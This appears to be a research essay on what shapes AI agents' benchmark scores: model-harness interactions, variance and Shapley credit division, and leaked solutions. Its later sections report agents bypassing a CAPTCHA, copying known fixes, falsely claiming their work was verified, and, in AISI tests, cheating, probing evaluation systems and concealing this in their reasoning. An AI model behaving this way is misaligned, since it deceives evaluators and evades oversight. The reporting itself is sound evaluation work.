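Liu and Han avoided much of the difficulty by calculating costs from separate counts of cached input, other input and output at each vendor's prices. Cost, like accuracy, depends on the pairing of model and harness. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. They attribute the differences to the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A harness that sends little text per step can still be expensive if the model needs more steps in it. Dan and colleagues likewise found that Kimi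 K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

### Why a harness suits one model and not another

Li and colleagues looked for causes by reading the records of matched runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses. In ten pairs of runs from OpenHands and PI, they found 192 occasions when the agent received a sign of a problem that it could act on. The model responded without a prompt from the harness in 180 of them. It most often diagnosed the fault or made a specific repair, which solved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. The models were generally good at fixing errors they could see, so their success depended heavily on whether the harness showed them the errors.

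The clearest example is PI's lack of a default time limit on commands, which ended Kimi K3's attempt to edit a picture. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, 34 runs in PI ended the same way. The other harnesses all set a limit by default. GPT-6 Astra tends to set its own limits, which helps explain why it can do so well in a harness that provides so little.

OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times, which prevents an agent from wasting money in an endless loop. This safeguard hurts Kimi's results because Kimi often calls the editing tool without including the text to be written, receives an error and makes the same call again. On one task, Kimi had worked out a design for the program but then repeated a faulty call four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. In PI and openJiuwen, Kimi passed the same task with the same design.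 Across the whole study, the safeguard ended 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's, and only one of the 55 scored above zero.

These 48 runs are about a sixth of Kimi's 282 runs in OpenHands. If they would otherwise have scored as well as Kimi's average run in openJiuwen, they account for a little over half of the gap between its scores in the two harnesses. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The cause is neither a general weakness of the model nor a general fault in OpenHands.

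A third cause is how the harness handles an output that reaches the maximum length before the model has finished. PI ends the run. openJiuwen keeps the unfinished reasoning and prompts the model to continue. It did this in 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero. Liu and Han independently found the same problem in OpenCode, which does not continue outputs that reach the limit. Qwen3.8-27B's low score there was associated with such outputs. This difference between harnesses would not appear with a model that writes briefly.

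How a harness manages a long conversation can matter even more, but only when context space is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, far less than current models can handle. One version of the harness sent the complete conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43, and the same change also helped three other models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, openJiuwen had to shorten Kimi's conversation in only 1 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the method of shortening could hardly have affected the result.

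Extra information can also help one model and hurt another. Zeng and colleagues told each model after every tool call how much of its context window was left. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

Some failures persist whatever the harness does. Of Kimi's 45 failed Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, 35 ended with a report that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a simple game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. Kimi compared one frame of its output with a different frame of its own model of the console, found no differences and declared the picture perfect, but 123 of its 61,440 pixels were wrong. When openJiuwen prompted it to check its work again, it spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty test. That prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks and did not decide the result in any of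 the pairs that Li and colleagues compared. A harness can return an error message, but it can't easily supply a correct test when neither it nor the model has one.

A harness can also raise a score by getting the model to do something its user might not want. On one task, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Under the PI, DSH and openJiuwen harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DSH then ended the run, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent the model a message telling it to continue with the task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and finished the task with full marks.

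These explanations rest on a small number of matched runs, chosen because their outcomes could be compared closely. The counts of hung commands, stopped runs and resumed runs are more reliable because they cover the whole study. Some of the gaps also have more ordinary causes. In PI, faults in the connection to the model's provider cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs. Li and colleagues count this against the harness because a sturdier one might have recovered, but PI might have scored higher if the connection had failed less often.

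### Why leaderboard data seem to disagree

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent scores and costs on nine benchmarks. It found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, which seems to contradict the variance shares. In the most extreme cases, a harness designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost.

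They first predicted each score from its cost and its benchmark, after transforming the scores so that an improvement from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. Cost and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

Their outcome is different from the pass rate. If one model solves more tasks than another but costs correspondingly more, much of its advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for price, because the price already predicts it. A harness that achieves the same pass rate with a tenth of the tokens does better on this outcome, but would show no advantage in a study of accuracy. This agrees with the crossed experiments, where harnesses often affected cost more than accuracy.

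The leaderboard is also far from a crossed design, in which every model would run in every harness, so comparing its harnesses mostly means comparing different models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports only two or three harnesses for each benchmark. The leaderboard's small version of SWE-bench Verified has 24 models but only 26 pairings of model and harness, so at most two models ran in both harnesses. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one did.

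Most of the harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to distinguish a good harness from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmark in their starting prediction for this reason. But a harness built for one benchmark still gets its own estimate for that benchmark, whereas a model gets a single estimate for all nine, even if it is good at programming and poor at browsing the web. The harness term can therefore fit the data more flexibly. The usual comparison is also between a specialized harness and one particular general-purpose harness, so if that general-purpose harness were weak, harness choice would look important everywhere. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results depend on this baseline.

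The crossed experiments are better evidence of how much accuracy changes when a user moves a model from one well-built harness to another. The leaderboard analysis is more relevant to someone who can choose a specialized harness and cares about cost. But this distinction doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found such large effects with a crossed design when Dan and colleagues mostly did not.

The effect of changing the harness depends partly on how difficult the tasks are. GLM-5.3 solves at least 95.6% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in every harness, so no harness could raise its score by more than 4.4 points. On 51 hard tasks selected by Dan and colleagues, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in PI, a difference of 22 points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. Kimi K3's spread across harnesses was 8 points on the hard tasks and 1.7 on the full set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points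 higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks, and 1.8 points higher on the others. Long, difficult tasks give a harness more opportunities to hang, lose information or stop too early. But hard sets, including the Terminal-Bench tasks that produced the reversal between Claude and GPT, are also small, so chance can produce larger differences.

How much the harness matters also depends on the model. Weak models tend to make more mistakes that a harness can catch or penalize, as Inkling and Kimi did. Published software repair scores collected by Guo and colleagues suggest the same trend over time. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% between harnesses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those of the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The trend is rough, because the figures come from different sources and the last range combines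 two models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested this more carefully by running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 80%, stronger models varied less between harnesses (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, so strong models were no longer less sensitive to the harness. Good models may be able to complete most of a task in any harness but still need a suitable one to get every detail right.

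When two models are close in ability, a small harness effect can decide which ranks higher. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved to another harness, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, the order mostly stayed the same.

Hardy and colleagues examined how far such rankings can be trusted, using the leaderboard's nine benchmarks and thirteen others. They calculated reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, each with a fixed model and harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone. A leaderboard that is a good guide for choosing an agent can therefore be a poor one for choosing a model to put in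 a different harness.

More tasks would hardly improve the model rankings. With an unlimited number of tasks, their formula for reliability on one benchmark becomes

*R* = *σ*²_M / (*σ*²_M + *σ*²_MH / *n*),

where *σ*²_M is the variance between models, *σ*²_MH is the variance from the interaction of model and harness, and *n* is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks no longer appears. If the two variances are equal, *R* is 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three, however long the test. On the actual leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited further tasks of the same type would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

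## Dividing the credit between model and harness

Hardy and colleagues used variances to judge how far one can trust a ranking of models. The same arithmetic seems to offer a way to divide the credit for an agent's performance, because an evaluator with a complete table of scores can calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model, the harness and their interaction. But the model's share of that variation may not measure how much it contributes to the agent's competence.

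### Two models in two harnesses

The calculation is easiest to follow with four scores. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Li and colleagues recorded these numbers of successes:

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57.14%) | 19 (30.16%) | 27.5 (43.65%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49.21%) | 38 (60.32%) | 34.5 (54.76%) |
| Average | 33.5 (53.17%) | 28.5 (45.24%) | 31 (49.21%) |

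The model effect is the difference between the two models' averages, which is 7 tasks, or 11.1 percentage points, in favor of GPT-6 Astra. The harness effect is the difference between the two harnesses' averages, which is 5 tasks, or 7.9 points, in favor of OpenHands. The interaction is how much the gap between the models changes with the harness. Claude leads by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in PI, so the gap changes by 24 tasks, or 38.1 points.

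To turn these effects into shares, an evaluator writes each score as a sum:

*S*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *α*_m + *β*_h + *γ*_mh.

Here *μ*, the average of all four scores, is 31 tasks. The model term *α* is +3.5 for GPT and −3.5 for Claude, and the harness term *β* is +2.5 for OpenHands and −2.5 for PI. Without an interaction, Claude in OpenHands would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks. It solved 36, so the interaction term *γ* is +6. *γ* is also +6 for GPT in PI, and −6 for the other two pairings.

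The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from *μ*. In a complete table, it equals the sum of the squares of the three terms: 3.5² + 2.5² + 6² = 12.25 + 6.25 + 36 = 54.5. The model therefore accounts for 22.5% of the variance, the harness for 11.5%, and the interaction for 66%.

This example has the largest interaction of the 60 tables of this size that can be made from five models and four harnesses. The calculation also doesn't account for luck, because Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. If each configuration's chance of passing any task equaled its overall pass rate, luck would typically move the 24-task interaction by about 8 tasks. Some interaction is therefore likely, even in a table picked for its large interaction. The model and harness effects are less certain. GPT leads by 14 tasks summed over both harnesses, and OpenHands leads by 10 summed over both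 models, but luck would typically move each of these leads by about 8 tasks too.

Running each pairing of model and harness several times can separate chance variation from the interaction between the two. *MedicalHarness* ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and variation between runs for 18%. These shares differed widely by type of task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness alone accounted for 25%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, variation between runs accounted for 40% and the model for only 36%.

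### The shares depend on the comparison

Li and colleagues' other scores show that the shares depend heavily on which harnesses are compared. Claude solved 22 tasks in DSH and 26 in openJiuwen, while GPT solved 33 and 34. Replacing OpenHands and PI with these two harnesses raises the model's share from 22% to 91%.

*ShellBench* makes a similar comparison, but luck affects its scores less because each is an average of 900 runs on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The table gives the shares calculated from both studies' published scores, and its last column includes any effect of luck.

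| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| Claude and GPT in DSH and openJiuwen | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| Li and colleagues' five models in four harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| *ShellBench*, 11 models in five harnesses | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| *ShellBench*, the top three models in five harnesses | 2% | 55% | 43% |

Adding weak models to a table raises the model's share of the credit, because they increase the spread between models. The 11 models in *ShellBench* average between 18.8% and 62.5%, while the top three are 1.1 points apart. Among those three, most of the harness's share comes from Claude Code. In that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2%, though both scored more than 62% in every other harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0% in Claude Code.

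For the long patient histories in *MedicalHarness*, changing the model moved the scores more than changing the harness did when all five models were included. The result reversed when only the three models that the study treats as its main ones were counted.

The shares also depend on what the evaluator counts as a result. *MedicalHarness* divided the variance of average scores, whereas Dan and colleagues divided the variance of individual successes and failures. This difference is one reason Dan and colleagues' model share was only 2.65%, and it means the two percentages can't be compared.

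### Shapley values

A variance share describes differences between configurations, so dividing the credit for a single score requires another method. Several researchers have borrowed one from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together.

Suppose the parts of an agent join it one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in the score when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score with only the parts in the set *S*, and there are *n* parts in total, the credit for part *i* is

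*φ*_i = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that lacks part *i*. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* arrive before *i*.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total. Two parts that make the same difference to every combination get equal credit. A part that never makes a difference gets none. If an evaluator adds the scores from two tests, each part's credit for the combined score is the sum of its credits for the two tests.

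If an agent scores 60 but its model and harness each score 0 alone, whichever part is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 60. Averaging over the two orders credits each part with 30. This average avoids the double counting that occurs when each part is credited with everything lost in its absence. The same problem made Zahedi and Ay's measures MC_A and MC_W give opposite answers for a lamp with a push button.

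But the 30–30 split is a convention. Under the condition of equal credit, any model and harness that each score 0 alone split their joint score in half, because removing either one loses the whole score. If a better model raises the joint score from 30 to 60, the credit of the unchanged harness doubles from 15 to 30.

An evaluator can get a more informative answer by comparing each part with a replacement instead of with nothing. Then the answer depends on the replacement. GPT-6 Astra's score of 60.3% in PI can be divided in at least these ways, using Li and colleagues' results:

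| Starting point | Its score | Credit to GPT-6 Astra | Credit to PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model and no harness | 0 | +30.2 | +30.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 3.2 | +50.0 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 57.1 | +11.1 | −7.9 |

In each row, the starting score and the two credits add up to 60.3, apart from rounding. PI's credit in the last row is negative because switching to PI lowers Claude's score by 27 points and raises GPT's by only 11. Yet PI is the best harness that Li and colleagues found for GPT on these tasks. All three divisions are correct Shapley values, and the method doesn't favor any starting point.

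*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CapaBench, a benchmark that tests language models in an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting. A small model, Llama 3 8B, initially runs all four. The researchers then substitute the model they want to test in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all, and calculate Shapley values from the success rates. A high value for planning means that the tested model plans better than Llama in this agent. It doesn't measure how much planning contributes to the agent, because the agent has a planning module in all 16 combinations. The harness also receives no credit, because it stays the same throughout.

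The result also depends on the score the evaluator chooses. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, estimated Shapley values for individual tools by giving an agent different subsets of them. For an arithmetic question, the calculator received by far the most credit. But the score was the similarity between the agent's response and the one it gave with all its tools, so a tool that led the agent to the same wrong answer every time would also get high credit. As a check, Horovicz removed the highest-valued tool for each question, which reduced similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-valued tool. This is weak confirmation, because the method uses the same kind of removal to calculate the values. Horovicz also notes that the method doesn't measure synergy between tools. If an answer needs both a calculator and an encyclopedia, each gets part of the credit, and the values don't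 show that one was useless without the other.

### Thirty-two versions of one harness

Five parts have 120 possible orders but only 32 combinations, few enough to test them all. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests every combination for a simple harness whose parts are blocks of text in the prompt. One block describes commands for searching, looking up words and submitting an answer. The other four tell the model to plan, keep track of what it has found, reason in a set format, or reflect after each step. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different documents. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one.

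| Part | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

The values add up to the difference between the score with all five parts (0.210) and the score with none (0.047). Liu reports that tool use captures 70% of the harness's total value, but that figure counts negative values as positive. Tool use accounts for about 108% of the actual gain, a share above 100% because planning and memory have negative values.

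The value for tool use is large partly because, as Liu acknowledges, the model doesn't know the command for submitting an answer without that block of text. Some of the credit for tools therefore belongs to the instructions for submitting, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the tools themselves.

Planning's negative value is more surprising, since many developers include planning instructions by default. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so the evidence that planning hurts on average is fairly weak. When Liu repeated part of the experiment ten times, adding planning to a setup with only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.222, which could easily be chance.

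The same part of a harness can help one model and hurt another. In the main experiment, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised Llama 3.1 70B's by the same amount. Both figures come from single runs, and their matching size is a coincidence. Over ten runs, the 8B model's loss averaged 0.040, but the 70B test was not repeated. Reflection's Shapley values don't show the difference in direction between the models, because its gains in some combinations cancel its losses in others. They are +0.004 for the small model and −0.001 for the large one (calculated from Liu's scores), so a developer who saw only these values would conclude that reflection hardly matters.

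With Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences almost disappear. Liu tested eight combinations and reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398, with 0.396 for tools alone and 0.398 for all five parts. Liu also reports that adding memory to one combination lowered Haiku's score by 5%, which is hard to reconcile with such a narrow range. If the range is right, instructions that disrupt a weak model have little effect on a capable one, at least on short question-answering tasks with a limit of four steps.

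### Why simple addition fits so well

Despite these reversals, a formula without interactions accounts for 91.6% of the variance in the 8B model's 32 scores. It starts from a base score and adds a fixed amount for each part present. Liu also tried adding a term for each pair of parts, but that formula was worse at predicting scores left out of the fitting. Liu concludes that developers can assess the parts independently.

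Most of the good fit comes from tool use. The 16 combinations with tool use average 0.204 and the 16 without it average 0.043, and this difference alone explains about 86% of the variance. Any formula that includes tool use will therefore appear to fit well. Among the 16 combinations with tool use, which are the only ones a developer would consider, adding a fixed amount for each of the other four parts explains only about 37% of the variance. Fitting four such amounts to 16 random numbers would explain 27% on average.

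Some of the remaining variance is luck, including part of what looks like the largest interactions. Tools with planning, reasoning and reflection scored 0.254 in the main experiment but averaged 0.170 over ten runs. With this much noise, a simpler formula can predict better even if real interactions exist, because a more complicated one partly fits the noise.

The formula also can't show how the value of tool use or reflection depends on the model, because all 32 combinations use the same one. Tool use has a value of 0.177 with the 8B model and about 0.30 with the 70B model. A developer who fitted the formula to the smaller model and still relied on it after upgrading would underestimate the value of tools and could be wrong about whether reflection helps or hurts.

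The task matters too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B model solved 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five parts, and 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, the best combination. A developer who added parts one at a time could reach that combination, because in the published scores adding reflection to tools raises the result to 33%, and adding reasoning then raises it to 43%. This contradicts Liu's argument that such a developer would stop at tools alone.

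### Bricks and mortar

Geneticists had a similar argument in the 1970s about heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences between members of a population. Some people took a high heritability to mean that changing the environment could do little to alter the trait. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that this confused two different questions.

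Lewontin's example is a wall built by two men. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to credit so many inches of a person's height to genes and so many to the environment. Scientists had avoided the difficulty by asking about variation in height instead, a change of question he thought they had made "almost without noticing it".

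Variance shares can't answer the original question because they depend on which genotypes and environments are common. Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Suppose one genotype does better in the cold and another in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance shows a strong effect of genotype and almost no interaction between genotype and temperature. Over the whole range of temperatures, neither genotype is better overall and the interaction is strong.

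Li and colleagues' table is a norm of reaction for agents, with models as genotypes and harnesses as environments. Even the sign of the model effect depends on how often people use each harness. GPT-6 Astra has a better average than Claude Opus 5 if people use OpenHands and PI equally often, but Claude has the better average if more than about 79% of the work is done in OpenHands. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses whether the standard distribution should be uniform, suit the researcher's interests, or reflect the population's history. For agents, the corresponding choice is between weighting all harnesses equally and weighting each by its use. Published decompositions weight them equally, usually without justification.

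Lewontin also warned that a factor's share of the variance is not the amount by which the variance would fall if that factor stopped varying. The four scores in the first example have a variance of 54.5. If everyone switches to PI, so that the harness no longer varies, the two remaining scores, 19 and 38, have a variance of 90.25, which is about two-thirds higher. If everyone switches to OpenHands instead, the variance falls to 6.25.

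A small share is therefore no evidence that a factor is unimportant. The harness accounts for 0.4% of the variance among the 11 models in *ShellBench*, either because models are insensitive to their harness or because the five harnesses are alike in the ways that affect performance. We can't tell from the percentage which explanation is right, or what effect a sixth harness might have. Lewontin makes the same point about inherited diseases, where a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when someone finds the right treatment.

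Lewontin allowed one exception, when the effects add up. If OpenHands helped every model complete 5 more tasks, that figure would hold whichever models an evaluator tested, although the percentages would still change with the range of models. But he rejected the usual reasons for assuming that effects add up. In particular, finding a small interaction in a narrow range of environments doesn't justify the assumption elsewhere. For example, the interaction is only 2% in the scores from DSH and openJiuwen, and someone who saw only those scores would not expect the reversal in OpenHands.

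Additive effects are still not quite enough to divide the credit for one score. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example where a division makes sense, asking whether gravity or an electrical force contributes more to a particle's acceleration. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, so each force has a definite size whether or not the other is present. No comparable laws give the number of tasks due to a model without a harness, or to a harness without a model. Even if OpenHands added exactly 5 tasks to every model's score in PI, the score in PI would still be a joint product of model and harness.

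### What the shares are good for

Analysis of variance is more useful for agents than for human genetics, where Lewontin concluded that the simple form "has no use at all". Part of the reason is that selection is much faster among agents. In the same article, Lewontin accepted that variance components can help predict how quickly selection will change a population, but he considered this an academic matter because human genes change so slowly. A company can pick one model and one harness from those on the market in an afternoon, and the variance shares indicate which choice deserves more of its attention.

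A buyer who can choose any of the 11 models and five harnesses in *ShellBench* should compare models first, because the model's share of the credit is 96%. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest gains almost 44 points on average, while moving from the weakest harness to the strongest gains 2.4. A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to the top three models should compare harnesses, because the model's share is then 2% and the harness's is 55%. The shares differ because the two buyers have different options.

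This use requires the buyer's options and tasks to resemble those tested, but it requires no claim about causes outside the table. Averages are also a poor basis for a choice when the model and harness interact strongly. In the first example, GPT is the better model on average and OpenHands the better harness, but together they solve 31 tasks, fewer than GPT in PI or Claude in OpenHands.

Evaluators of agents also have an advantage over human geneticists because they can run an identical copy of a model in every harness. Lewontin regretted that norms of reaction for complex human traits can't be measured because the same genotype can't grow up in several environments. Variance shares are most valuable when the full table can't be measured, but evaluators of agents can often measure it.

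### What an evaluator can report

Evaluators should therefore report the full table of scores first, with the number of tasks and runs behind each score. They can then state the effect of each replacement. When OpenHands replaces PI, Claude Opus 5 completes 17 more of the 63 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completes 7 fewer, so the average gain of 5 tasks does not describe the effect on either model.

The evaluator can also report how far each score is from what the averages predict, to highlight unusually good or bad pairings. *When Agents Fail* does this for the percentage of runs that end normally and leave a result the grader can use, and it gives an interval for each figure by repeatedly resampling the tasks. These differences also depend on which other models and harnesses are in the table. Claude in OpenHands is 9.5 points above the prediction in the two-by-two example and 15.5 points above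 it when all five models and four harnesses are included. In *When Agents Fail*, some pairings were better than predicted on one benchmark and worse on another, so averaging over benchmarks can hide these differences.

An evaluator who reports variance shares should list the models and harnesses, state how much weight each received, and separate the interaction from variation between runs, which requires repeated runs. Liu and Han note that earlier comparisons of harnesses ran each combination only once or twice, and they cite an experiment in which ten reruns of one model in one harness gave scores that spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points. An evaluator who reports Shapley values should also describe the starting point and any other changes that came with a part, such as the command for submitting answers in Liu's experiment.

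*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what a single part of a harness changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. *MedicalHarness* comes close to this with a small harness whose mechanisms the researchers could switch off one at a time. Hiding the tools behind a search function left Qwen3.6-35B's score on clinical calculations unchanged but tripled its token use. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks by 18 points but did not lower Qwen's. Switching off the summaries of earlier conversation lowered Qwen's score on browser tasks from 44% to about 5%, because 67 of its 72 runs then exceeded the input limit. The researchers had set that limit at 65,536 tokens to make summaries necessary. When they tested commercial and open-source harnesses with the models' full context windows, summarization occurred in only 2% to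 5% of runs.

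## Checking what the task environment gives away or withholds

Crossed experiments keep the task environments the same, so they can't show how much the environments contribute. In any harness, an agent's score may be too high if it can find the published solution to a task, and will be too low if the tests reject correct work. Evaluators have found both problems in the same benchmarks.

### Copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro

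Each of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro asks the agent to make a change that a software project's developers have already made, and hidden tests check the result. The developers' own version is usually still on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version they later used to compare harnesses, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks.

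The uncorrected score includes all 351 tasks, worth 48.0 percentage points. The 237 that held up are worth 32.4 points, so the uncorrected score is 15.6 points too high. Marking every copied solution as a failure would be a larger error, because it would remove 32.4 points that the model could earn without copying. Terminal-Bench has a rule of this kind for its leaderboard, which gives a trial zero if the agent found the solution on the internet. The rule discourages copying, but scores under it understate what the model could have done offline.

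Bad luck may explain some of the 114 lost tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), helps show how much luck matters. Dan and colleagues report that, with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Luck alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it probably explains only a small part of the 186.

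Jain measured the effect at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard setup. A second model read the run records and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the projects' history and blocked most of the web, the score fell to 73.0%. By that count, the model had retrieved fixes for about 400 tasks, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks under the restrictions, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of the 400 without retrieving anything. In Dan and colleagues' case, the proportion was about two-thirds.

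Access to answers can also change which of two models scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the standard setup but trails it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the restricted one. Such access can exaggerate the benefit of extra reasoning as well. Raising Opus 4.8's effort setting from high to maximum adds 8.1 points in the standard setup but only 2.8 in the restricted one. The size of these gaps depends on the prompt. Jain saw the model try to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

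Agents can find answers in many places besides the web. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the original change to the project. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier work, because the agents shared a computer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to rerun the code behind a research paper, had shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the result. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), 60 environments returned some form of the reference solution to the model, most often in the feedback it received.

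Removing one source of the answer may only lead the agent to another. After the *Avalon-M1* team removed the project history from one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Changes to the environment also cannot remove what a model memorized in training. In a cricket-betting environment, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, perhaps because the model remembered some of the results.

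### Grading in a fresh copy

SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran on the same simulated machine the agent had just used. The agent's task is to produce a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, but it can also change other things on the machine, including installed software. A solution may then pass the tests because of a change that isn't in the patch and that a user would never receive.

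Dan and colleagues now save the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there. With the network blocked, agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes couldn't download a component they needed, so they made a substitute outside the patch. These solutions passed on the agent's machine but failed in the fresh copy.

Grading in a fresh copy can also pass correct work that would otherwise fail, because compiled files left on the agent's machine could make the grader run the old version of the code. It won't reveal a substitute component inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches. When the two grades disagree, they grade the patch twice more in fresh copies and take the majority result.

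### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by asking models to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five models cheated or tried to in some runs, although no prompt told them to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched online for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI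 thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

These figures count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. The rates are probably too low, because the automated monitor can miss some attempts.

In one case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A score of zero on that task would not have been evidence of low ability, and an evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed the attempted break-in.

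An evaluator has to examine what the agent did, because neither the models' answers about their behavior nor their written reasoning was a reliable check. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning text in 87% of the cheating cases and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

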